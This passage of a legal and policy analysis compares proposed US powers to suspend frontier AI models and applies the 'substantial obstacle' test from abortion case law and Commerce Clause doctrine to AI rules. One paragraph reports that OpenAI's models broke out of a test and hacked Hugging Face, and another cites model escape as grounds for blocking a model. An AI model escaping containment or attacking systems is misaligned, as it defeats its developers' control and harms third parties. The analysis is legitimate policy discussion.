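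The framework offers several options for blocking a model without recommending a particular option. In the main option, a government agency could act if a developer's own assessment or an outside evaluation found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. It could also act if those reviews were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or didn't get enough time and access. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

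Under this test, the government would not have to weigh the model's benefits or show that a danger is imminent. In that respect, it could act earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. But one of the suggested safeguards would bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists discovered a danger that the evaluator had missed, they might have to persuade an evaluator before the agency could act. Depending on evaluators in this way would give companies a strong reason to hire lenient ones, so the framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

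Another suggested safeguard is to make the agency go to court. Anthropic proposed this in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress in the autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the same 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

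Baker Botts adds that no recent incident at a leading AI company has caused damage on that scale. The power might still have been useful, because the test would let the government act on the risk of such damage before it happens.

The draft is narrower than the framework in some ways that suit Anthropic. The framework's main option required a significant risk, while the draft requires a near-term one. The framework also listed automated AI research among the dangers developers must assess, but it isn't among the grounds Baker Botts describes for blocking a model. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the bill represents the framework's proposals.

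Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Developers would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

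| Proposal | What would justify stopping a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with court review after the final order |
| Anthropic's framework, main option | A finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or an evaluator, or inadequate reviews | An agency, or a court at the agency's request |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term risk above 50 people or $1 billion | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
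| AI Kill Switch Act | Capability for catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security |

### Nineteen days in June

The US government did not need any of these laws to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models on June 12, 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad. The models returned on July 1. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the action as part of a system that works like licensing even though no law requires a license.

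An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But after the government showed that it could remove a model from the market, developers had a strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

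The government had published neither a level of capability or harm above which it would act nor a comparison of the models' benefits and risks. So a developer couldn't tell whether the government would stop its next model, and the public couldn't tell whether the withdrawal had prevented a disaster or deprived people of two useful models for 19 days. Officials may have had excellent reasons, but without a published test, nobody outside the government could check them. The secrecy continued into the autumn, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

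Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would partly address this by being the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction made substantially on that ground. But this protection depends on the government's reason for the restriction. If officials said they were restricting a model to keep it from foreign rivals, they could argue that Section 8 didn't apply, and the developer would have to prove that the real reason was different.

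### Is an imminent risk too late?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the government has to wait until an attack is close, a suspension can come too late to prevent the use of a biological weapon. For example, a model might teach a group in January how to grow a dangerous virus that the group is ready to release in November. The government would suspend the model in October, when the group no longer needs it. A suspension is more useful during a cyberattack that the model itself is carrying out, because stopping the model may stop the attack.

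The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than this objection, which assumes the harm must be about to happen. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material *chance* of harm. Read literally, the chance has to exist now, but the attack could be ten months away. On that reading, the Secretary could have suspended the virus-teaching model in January.

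Under the literal reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, because any model with a material catastrophic risk today has a present one. Every three months, large developers would have to send the government a summary of such risks from their internal use of models, and a company that candidly reported a material risk might be supplying the evidence for the Secretary's finding. Some companies would probably respond by reporting less. A judge might therefore read "imminent" in something closer to its ordinary sense, which would bring back Fathom's objection.

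In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in itself posed no realistic threat of 50 deaths, so if the law requires the harm to be close, the Secretary probably couldn't have issued an order. If the law requires only a present chance of harm, the Secretary could have argued that models able to do this, at a company unable to contain them, posed a material risk of a much worse attack. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped either, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

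The usual objection to a lower bar is that officials could abuse it. An official who can stop any model that poses a "significant" risk can threaten a company that has offended the president, or protect one that has donated generously. Almost every advanced model poses some risk that a motivated official could call significant, so a company could rarely be sure that its model wouldn't be stopped. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit this abuse by requiring the government to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.

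The June case supports part of this reply, because it shows that officials will use a vague power and that a company can lose its best products before anybody explains the standard. But it doesn't show that the bar for stopping a model has to be high. The government could face a low bar and still have to publish its reasons, prove them to a judge and treat rival companies equally. A high bar is weak protection if the same official decides whether the model has reached it and no court can review the decision for 45 days. Anthropic's draft includes both a high bar and review by a judge, which gives developers two protections but makes the public wait longer.

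The length of a suspension matters too. In the earlier example, suspending the antibiotics model for 45 days led to 10 deaths, so it was worth doing if the chance of an attack on 100,000 people was above 0.01%. A year's suspension would lead to about 80 deaths, so the chance would have to be above 0.08%. A law could therefore allow a short suspension on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for a long one. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. A provisional order needs less proof than a final one, but both require an imminent catastrophic risk.

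Fathom's suggestion avoids some of the dispute, because the government could act early without shutting a model down. It could fine a company that ignored its verifier's corrections, or block the company's next model until it made them. A mistaken fine does much less damage than a mistaken suspension, so the government could be required to show less before imposing a fine. But under the FRONTIER Act, those corrections are the changes the verifier thinks the company needs to make to pass the balancing test. A company facing a fine would naturally argue that its model was useful enough to make the corrections unnecessary, and a judge would have to decide how much benefits such as antibiotics were worth.

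## Where does the substantial-obstacle standard come from, and how do courts apply it?

The substantial-obstacle standard comes from American abortion law. Under it, a judge considers a rule's burden but doesn't weigh it against the benefits. A threshold of this kind is supposed to spare judges from having to put a value on things like future antibiotics. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but the earlier cases still show how such a test works and how judges can end up weighing burdens against benefits anyway.

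### Casey and the one percent

Under *Roe v. Wade* (1973), states could hardly regulate abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in several opinions in the 1980s that only "undue" burdens should count against a law, and the U.S. Supreme Court adopted that idea in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). O'Connor and two other justices wrote in the main opinion that a law with a valid purpose could make abortions somewhat more expensive or harder to get, just as a state can limit which candidates appear on a ballot without violating the right to vote. A burden was "undue" only if the law, on purpose or not, created a "substantial obstacle" for women who wanted an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb.

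The three justices described this test as a means of "reconciling" the state's interest in potential life with the woman's liberty. They considered both interests when they chose the test, as legislators do when they set a speed limit, and later judges were supposed to apply it.

The case concerned a Pennsylvania law that, among other things, required women to wait 24 hours between receiving certain information and having an abortion. The trial judge found that the delay was often much longer than a day, because women had to visit a distant clinic twice, and that it was "particularly burdensome" for the poorest. The justices called this a close question but upheld the wait, because the trial judge had not found that it was a substantial obstacle, even for the women it affected most.

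The Court struck down only the part that required married women, with a few exceptions, to tell their husbands. Many women had good reason to fear violence if they did, and the Court thought the requirement would stop them as surely as a ban. Pennsylvania argued that the requirement affected only about 1% of women who had abortions, since about 20% were married and about 95% of those told their husbands anyway. The Court answered that the analysis should begin with that 1%, because a law's effect on people it doesn't restrict is irrelevant. A law was invalid if it would be a substantial obstacle in "a large fraction" of the cases where it was relevant.

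The choice of denominator can decide a case. Suppose 10,000 women seek abortions in a year, and the notice rule restricts 100 of them and stops 60. It stops 0.6% of all the women but 60% of those it restricts, so it fails. Now suppose the waiting period restricts all 10,000 and stops 300. It stops five times as many women, but only 3% of those it restricts, so it would probably survive. A narrow rule can therefore be easier to challenge than a broad one that does more damage. (This applies to attacks on a whole law. Someone whom a rule hits unusually hard can sometimes challenge it in that person's own case.)

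### Putting benefits on the scale

In 2013, Texas required every doctor who performed abortions to have admitting privileges, meaning the right to admit and treat patients, at a hospital within 30 miles. Previously, a clinic could rely on an arrangement with another doctor who had privileges. Hospitals often granted privileges only to doctors who admitted a minimum number of patients a year. Abortions rarely led to complications that needed a hospital, so doctors who performed them had almost nobody to admit and couldn't qualify.

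The number of facilities offering abortions in Texas fell from about 40 to about 20, and the number of women of reproductive age living in a county more than 200 miles from a provider rose from about 10,000 to 290,000. The state said the law protected patients' health, but the trial judge found no significant health problem for it to solve.

In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the requirement down. The majority wrote that courts must consider a law's burdens "together with the benefits", and it approved of the trial judge's weighing one against the other. It concluded that the medical benefits were too small to justify the burden, but also that the requirement was a substantial obstacle, which would have been enough to strike it down under the 1992 definition, so lower courts couldn't be sure whether the weighing had affected the outcome.

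Some lower courts had begun to weigh a law's benefits against its burdens before this. Bachiochi's *The chief justice restores the Casey standard* traces the practice to a 2013 opinion by Judge Richard Posner. The practice had some basis in *Casey*, where the main opinion condemned "unnecessary" health regulations that created a substantial obstacle. A judge can't tell whether a regulation is unnecessary without asking what it achieves. But the same opinion rejected any law that created a substantial obstacle, even one that furthered a valid interest, which suggests that benefits couldn't save such a law.

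### Roberts's two steps

Louisiana passed an almost identical law in 2014. The state had three clinics and five doctors to serve about 10,000 women a year. The trial judge monitored the doctors' attempts to get privileges for more than 18 months and found that the law would leave one or two clinics and one or two doctors. Some women in northern Louisiana would have to travel about 320 miles to New Orleans.

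In *June Medical Services L. L. C. v. Russo* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court struck this law down too, but the five justices who voted to do so disagreed about why. Four of them weighed the law's benefits against its burdens, as the Court had in the 2016 Texas case. Chief Justice John Roberts, the fifth, refused to do that weighing. He had dissented in the Texas case and still thought it was wrong, but he felt bound by precedent to treat the same burden in the same way.

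In Roberts's account, a court first asks whether the state has a legitimate purpose and whether the law is reasonably related to it. If so, the court asks only whether the law imposes a substantial obstacle. The law's benefits can matter at the first step, as evidence that it is related to its stated purpose, but the court never weighs them against the burden.

Roberts supported this reading with the results of earlier cases. In 1992 the Court had upheld the 24-hour wait even though the trial judge found that it did nothing for women's health. In 1997 it had upheld a Montana rule that only doctors could perform abortions. The challengers argued that all the health evidence contradicted the state's reason for the rule, but the Court replied that this argument couldn't succeed without evidence of a substantial obstacle.

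The Louisiana law fails under either test. A judge who weighs benefits against burdens would find that the state would lose most of its abortion doctors for almost no benefit, since it couldn't identify any patient the requirement would have helped. A judge using Roberts's method would accept that protecting health is a legitimate purpose. But even if the law were reasonably related to that purpose, the judge would find that the clinic closures and long journeys made it a substantial obstacle.

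Roberts added that the challengers had to show that the law itself caused the burden. If the doctors had made only a halfhearted attempt to get privileges, the court couldn't have blamed the law for their failure. The trial judge had found that all five tried in good faith.

### Two laws that divide the tests

The two tests give different results when a law has a light burden and no benefit, or a heavy burden and a large benefit. Suppose a state with 10,000 patients a year passes two more laws. One requires each patient to fill in a health questionnaire, which adds $20 to the bill. Legislators hoped it would reveal dangerous allergies, but the clinics already ask the same questions.

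The other sets equipment standards that only one of the state's three clinics can meet. The two that can't meet them close, and patients face the same long journeys and waiting times as in Louisiana. But the better equipment prevents 20 deaths a year.

| Law | Weighing benefits against burdens | Roberts's two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Falls, because $200,000 a year buys nothing | Stands, because $20 is not a substantial obstacle |
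| Louisiana's admitting privileges | Falls | Falls |
| Equipment standards | May stand, because it saves 20 lives a year | Falls, because it is a substantial obstacle |

Roberts's method therefore makes light burdens easier for the government to defend and heavy ones harder. Bachiochi, who welcomed Roberts's opinion, emphasized that it left legislatures free to pass health rules that created no substantial obstacle. But the equipment standards show that once a rule does create one, a government can't defend it by proving that it saves lives, whether 20 a year or 20,000.

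### Which opinion counts?

After June 2020, lower courts had to decide whether to keep weighing a law's benefits against its burdens. When no five justices agree on the reasons for a decision, American courts normally follow the Marks rule, named after a 1977 case. Under that rule, the binding position is that of the justices who agreed with the result "on the narrowest grounds".

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and six other states, ruled within six weeks in *Hopkins v. Jegley* (reproduced on FindLaw). A trial judge had blocked four Arkansas abortion laws in 2017 after weighing their benefits and burdens. The appeals court held that Roberts's opinion was binding because the Louisiana law would have survived without his vote. It lifted the order blocking the Arkansas laws and told the trial judge to reconsider. It also noted that the four dissenting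 justices had rejected the weighing too, so five justices opposed it.

The Sixth Circuit agreed, according to the Federalist Society's *A Circuit Split Emerges on Post-June Medical Abortion Standards*. The circuit court reasoned that when the Supreme Court strikes down a law, the narrowest opinion is the one that would invalidate the fewest laws. Roberts would strike down laws that had no reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose or that created a substantial obstacle. The other four justices would strike down those and also laws like the questionnaire.

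That reasoning depends on what the four would do with the equipment standards. If the four would uphold the standards because of the lives saved, Roberts would strike down a law that they would keep, and neither opinion would be narrower. The Sixth Circuit had to assume that the four would strike the standards down too. This is plausible, since they said they were applying the 1992 test, but they had no reason to decide the question in a case where the benefits were close to zero. A Fifth Circuit panel concluded that the two opinions were too different for Roberts's to be the narrower, but the full court later threw out the panel's decision.

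Smith (2022) reports in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that by 2022 the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits were following Roberts, while the Seventh and Eleventh still weighed benefits against burdens. So the questionnaire would probably have been lawful in Arkansas (Eighth Circuit) and at risk in Illinois (Seventh Circuit). Smith also sees a difficulty in the Marks rule, which let one justice's opinion displace what a majority had decided four years earlier. In another 2020 case, Justice Neil Gorsuch had called that idea "dubious", while Justice Samuel Alito saw nothing wrong with it.

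### "Undue relative to what?"

Dorf, in *Two Cheers for the Roberts Concurrence in the Judgment in June Medical*, objects that the word "undue" already implies comparing the burden with something, most naturally the benefit. *The Difference a Whole Woman Makes*, in the Yale Law Journal, makes the same argument and quotes the view that even a slight burden may be undue if the medical grounds for it are weak enough.

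The justices in *Casey* defined "undue burden" as shorthand for a substantial obstacle, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of "undue" shouldn't matter. Dorf concedes that this is the most straightforward reading.

Dorf's other argument is harder to answer. The test also forbids laws whose *purpose* is to create a substantial obstacle, and a law that achieves nothing else may well have that purpose. For example, a state might make women pass an exam on the history of abortion law, supposedly to inform their choice. Even if the exam fell just short of a substantial obstacle, Dorf thinks a court that considered benefits could strike down the requirement simply because the information is irrelevant to the choice.

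Roberts's first step might rule out the exam too, if judges were strict about whether a law is "reasonably related" to its purpose. The Montana case suggests they wouldn't be. A stricter first step would protect people from pointless rules, but judges would have to study benefits in every case. They still wouldn't have to compare those benefits with the burden, which Roberts considered impossible.

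Roberts wrote that nobody could objectively assign weights to potential life and a woman's liberty, or compare the two. Without a common unit, weighing them would be like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, a comparison he took from a 1988 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. He argued that judges who pretended they could do this would be acting as legislators.

Yee-Wallace, a deputy attorney general of Idaho who had filed a brief supporting Louisiana, objects in *Chief Justice Roberts reins in the cavalry of abortion providers* that weighing gave trial judges almost unlimited discretion over abortion laws. Yee-Wallace writes that after 2016, providers sued in 12 states, in some cases over laws that had been in force for years.

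Dorf replies that judges don't have to weigh every consideration. The dispute in the Texas and Louisiana cases was about whether admitting privileges made patients safer, which doctors can help a court answer. Nobody needed to weigh a potential life against a woman's freedom to shape her own. If admitting privileges don't make patients safer, any burden exceeds the benefit, so a court doesn't need a common unit to compare the two.

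The equipment standards are a much harder case for Dorf, because a judge would have to compare 20 deaths with thousands of women's access to abortion. Roberts's doubts about judges are most convincing here. But under Roberts's method the judge strikes the law down without considering the 20 deaths, and someone who distrusts judges might prefer to leave that decision to the legislature.

Roberts's method also leaves judges discretion, because nobody defined "substantial" with a number. Louisiana argued that its law would have to make abortion "nearly impossible" to get, and the four justices who weighed benefits against burdens rejected that test as too strict. The main 1992 opinion accepted that a rising cost could become a substantial obstacle "at some point" without saying at what point. Bachiochi describes the question as heavily dependent on the facts in each state. A judge might sincerely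 find a 100-mile drive substantial when the law behind it is pointless but tolerable when the law saves lives, and would then be weighing benefits against burdens without having to explain how.

### What Dobbs ended

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. When an abortion law is challenged under the former right, courts now uphold it if legislators could rationally have thought it would serve a legitimate interest. This is close to applying Roberts's first step without his second.

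*Dobbs* rested mainly on the holding that the Constitution doesn't protect abortion, which has little bearing on how well the standard would protect some other activity. But the majority also cited the difficulty of applying the test, including disagreement among appeals courts. After 30 years of lawsuits, judges still disagreed about whether to weigh a law's benefits against its burdens. A new law that uses the standard could at least settle that question in its text.

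Other areas of law still use similar thresholds, although crossing one doesn't always decide the case. Under the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act, for example, a person must first show that the government has substantially burdened their exercise of religion. The government can still win by showing that the burden is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. Once a court finds a substantial burden, it therefore has to consider why the government imposed it, which it could not do under Roberts's method.

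### Cantaloupes and pigs

The law of interstate commerce combines a burden threshold with open balancing. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. It applies mainly to laws that favor a state's own businesses, but it can also apply to laws that treat everyone alike.

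The test for such even-handed laws comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that buyers would know their origin. The grower already packed them across the border in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant to comply. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower. It held that an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Goldsmith and Volokh quote this passage in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*.

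This is a balancing test that favors the state. If a court could measure a burden of 12 and a benefit of 10, the law would presumably stand, because a burden of 12 isn't clearly excessive relative to that benefit, though a burden of 100 would be.

The Court returned to this test in 2023, in a case about a California pork law. Voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2%. The trial judge dismissed the case before trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. FindLaw's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2024) reproduces the opinions, in which the justices split into four groups.

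| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |
| Total | 6 yes, 3 no | 5 yes, 4 no | 5 to uphold, 4 to send back |

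The producers lost even though a majority of the justices agreed with them on each question. For the case to proceed, five justices had to think both that courts could do the weighing and that the burden was substantial, and only four did.

Gorsuch, writing for three justices, considered farmers' costs incommensurable with Californians' moral objections to cruelty and worries about food poisoning, meaning that the two sides had no common measure. He used the same line about the rock that Roberts had quoted three years earlier, and added, "Your guess is as good as ours." He thought voters should make choices of this kind, and they had already made this one by passing the ban with about 63% of the vote.

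This time Roberts took the other side, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with him that courts can generally weigh unlike things and often have to in other areas of law. His two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because he read the 1992 abortion test as excluding a comparison that the *Pike* test expressly requires. But if judges can compare the price of pork with the suffering of pigs, it is harder to argue that they can't compare burdens with benefits.

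Sotomayor and Justice Elena Kagan didn't reach the weighing stage, because they read *Pike* as requiring a substantial burden on interstate commerce and thought the producers hadn't alleged one. In abortion law, a substantial burden was enough to defeat a law under Roberts's two steps, but under *Pike* it only leads the court to weigh the burden against the law's benefits. The equipment standards that saved 20 lives would fail Roberts's test, while a law that placed a comparable burden on interstate trade could survive under *Pike*.

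Goldsmith and Volokh think the narrow ground, the lack of a substantial burden, is almost certainly the one that binds lower courts. If so, judges may be able to dismiss many of these cases without any weighing, even though six justices said judges are capable of it.

The justices who disagreed about whether the burden was substantial were partly measuring different things. Gorsuch and the three who joined that part of the opinion relied on a 1978 case about a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations. The Court held that the Constitution protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their preferred ways of doing business. By that reasoning, pork producers who didn't want to change their barns could leave California, and other out-of-state producers could take their customers. Roberts replied that the producers had described harm to the whole national market,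 beyond the cost of compliance.

Suppose a rule costs one company $50 million in lost sales, and a competitor in another state gains all of them. The burden is heavy if measured by the company's losses, but it may be zero if measured by the amount of trade between states. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that internet companies likewise can't object to a state law merely because they would prefer to offer one product nationwide. Their argument also matters to AI developers who challenge state laws on this ground.

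## How would a substantial-obstacle standard work for limits on AI?

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave a federal court a chance to decide how heavily a state may burden AI developers when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Among other claims, it argued that the law interfered with interstate commerce by reaching work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being (National Law Review, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026), then replaced it in May before any court had ruled on the suit (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

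The ruling in another of xAI's suits rested on a different issue. In September a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", partly because xAI had sued only five days before the ban took effect (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the ruling). So neither case settled how heavy a burden on AI is too heavy. Legislators and lawyers have suggested several tests, which differ greatly in how much a government would have to prove.

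### From a conceivable reason to a compelling one

*Roe* and *Casey* protected a right that judges had found in the Constitution, although the text doesn't explicitly mention it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI rules don't touch any right of that kind. If so, a court hearing a claim that an AI rule violates such a right will apply the least demanding test, which courts already use for most economic rules. The rule will pass if the court can conceive of a legitimate reason for it, even if the legislature had a different reason in mind. (Free speech claims are separate.) A developer therefore can't simply ask a judge to apply the abortion cases to AI, and a legislature would have to write the substantial-obstacle standard into a law.

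The Commerce Clause test is more demanding, because courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that several state proposals would fail it. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and they worry most about small companies without a legal department. They cite a finding that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. But New York's RAISE Act, one of their main targets, applied even in its original form only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, which excludes most start-ups.

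*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues the opposite. In the 1990s, websites couldn't tell where their visitors were, so one state's law could determine what the whole country saw. Companies can now identify a user's location and change their products state by state. The essay therefore predicts that challenges will fail unless a company has concrete evidence that it can't comply or that complying would cost too much. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, also thinks most state AI rules fall within the states' authority.

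Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't keep it out of New York. The essay's argument works well for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. Neither argument fits training very well. A company can switch off a feature in one state, but it trains a model once for everybody, so one state's limit on training would affect customers in every state.

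President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on Commerce Clause grounds. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog about a leaked draft of the order, argues that courts shouldn't hear many of these federal suits because they would let the president take over decisions that belong to Congress. When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit in Colorado, it announced an equal protection claim.

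The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but doesn't define the phrase. It also proposes that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all, and shouldn't "unduly burden" people who use AI for things that would be legal without it. If Congress enacted those words without defining them, judges would have to decide whether a burden is undue because it is heavy or because the law achieves too little, a question they disagreed about for 30 years in abortion cases.

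The most demanding test is already law in Montana. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This applies to testing requirements and permits as well as bans, and the definition of computational resources is broad enough to include manual tools such as slide rules. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the Act lists a few, such as fighting fraud and stopping nuisances from data centers.

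The Act constrains only state and local government, so it would not affect a federal limit on training. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could also amend or override it. In practice it mostly protects people from cities, counties and state agencies.

ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, has a *Right to Compute Act* with nearly the same wording. Similar bills have made less progress elsewhere. Ohio's was still in a House committee in March 2026 (Ohio Legislature, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*), and New Hampshire's went to further study and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). South Carolina legislators have introduced another.

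Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, defend these laws on the grounds that lawful computing should be presumptively free. They object to compute thresholds in particular. They argue that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have infringed the right even though it targeted only the largest developers, because it imposed requirements on models based on their scale rather than any harm they had caused.

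| Test | What a rule with a light burden needs | What a rule with a heavy burden needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | A conceivable legitimate reason | The same |
| Commerce Clause | A legitimate local purpose, and benefits that the burden doesn't clearly exceed | The same, so much larger benefits |
| Substantial obstacle | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link to it | Nothing is enough |
| Montana | A compelling interest, necessity and narrow tailoring | The same |
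| White House proposal | Unclear | Unclear |

How strict the substantial-obstacle standard is depends on how heavy a burden the rule imposes. The standard is almost as lenient as ordinary review when the burden is light, but when the burden is heavy, it is stricter than Montana's test, which a government can satisfy by proving that the rule is necessary.

### What the drafters would have to decide

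None of these laws and proposals uses Chief Justice Roberts's two steps, so the standard described here is hypothetical and based on the abortion cases. Suppose Congress passes a law under which a limit on AI stands if it has a legitimate aim, is reasonably related to that aim, and doesn't place a substantial obstacle in the way of a protected activity. The law would have to specify the activity, which could be training a model, releasing it, using it, or entering the market as a new company.

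The abortion cases protected women's access, and a clinic's closure counted because patients then had to travel farther. A law that similarly protected access to AI would let more rules stand than one that protected developers. If an agency blocks the antibiotics model, the company cannot release it at all, but the block may hardly affect scientists, who can use a rival model unless the blocked one was the only one good enough. New companies might even benefit from having one fewer competitor.

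Legitimate aims are easy to find, such as preventing a biological attack, though shielding a local company from competition would not count. The purpose test is more of a problem, because under *Casey* a law also failed if its purpose was to create a substantial obstacle. A ban on large training runs is meant to stop them, so a judge who read the test literally would strike down every ban without looking at its effects. The statute could avoid this by prohibiting only rules that obstruct AI as an end in itself, and not rules that obstruct it to prevent some harm.

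The judge must also measure the burden on the developer against some baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. CubCloud AI, a company with 18 employees, runs an 850-square-foot data center in Missoula, Montana, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). In October 2026 the city changed its zoning code to keep data centers from expanding, and CubCloud sued under the Right to Compute Act. The company complies with the new code today but says it can't grow, as KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* reports. A judge who used CubCloud's current operations as the baseline would find no burden, while one who used its plan for a second building would find that the code blocks the plan entirely.

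The baseline for measuring a rule's burden on AI developers should probably be what they would have done without the rule, since much of their activity is planned growth. But companies can exaggerate their plans, so a judge might want evidence such as chip orders. The baseline should also include what other laws already require, because a federal duty that repeats a California one adds almost nothing to the burden.

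### Ten companies out of a thousand

Whether a court upholds a ban can depend on which companies the judge counts. Suppose that 1,000 companies train AI models. Fifty of them train large general-purpose models, and ten of those fifty plan to train one with more than 10^26 operations next year. Congress bans training above 10^26 operations.

| Group the judge counts | Companies | Share whose plans the ban stops |
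|---|---|---|
| Everyone who trains AI models | 1,000 | 1% |
| Developers of large general-purpose models | 50 | 20% |
| Developers planning to exceed 10^26 | 10 | 100% |

The government would argue that a ban affecting 1% of developers can't be a substantial obstacle. Pennsylvania made a similar argument about its husband-notification rule in *Casey* and lost. If the judge follows *Casey* and counts only the developers the ban restricts, the ban stops all of them.

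Counting companies may also be the wrong approach. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. If that is still true and the largest planned run is 10^27 operations, the ban would affect 1% of the companies but roughly 90% of the computing.

Under *Casey*'s method, a ban always seems to stop everyone it restricts, because the people it restricts are those who want to do the banned thing. A limit of 10^30 operations that only one company wanted to exceed would therefore fail, just as a limit of 10^24 would. The method made more sense in *Casey* because the protected activity, having an abortion, was broader than the restricted one, having an abortion without telling one's husband. A woman could, at least in principle, tell her husband and still have an abortion.

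A developer can likewise obey the ban and still train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If the protected activity is training general-purpose models, the ban restricts ten companies but doesn't stop any of them. The judge then has to decide how much worse the smaller models are.

That depends partly on how fast developers learn to do more with less. Suppose, as before, that the compute needed for any given ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^26 after a year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two, so a company could build its equivalent under the limit a little over two years from now. On those assumptions, the ban delays that ability and doesn't prevent it. (Progress might slow under a ban, if finding better methods requires large experiments.)

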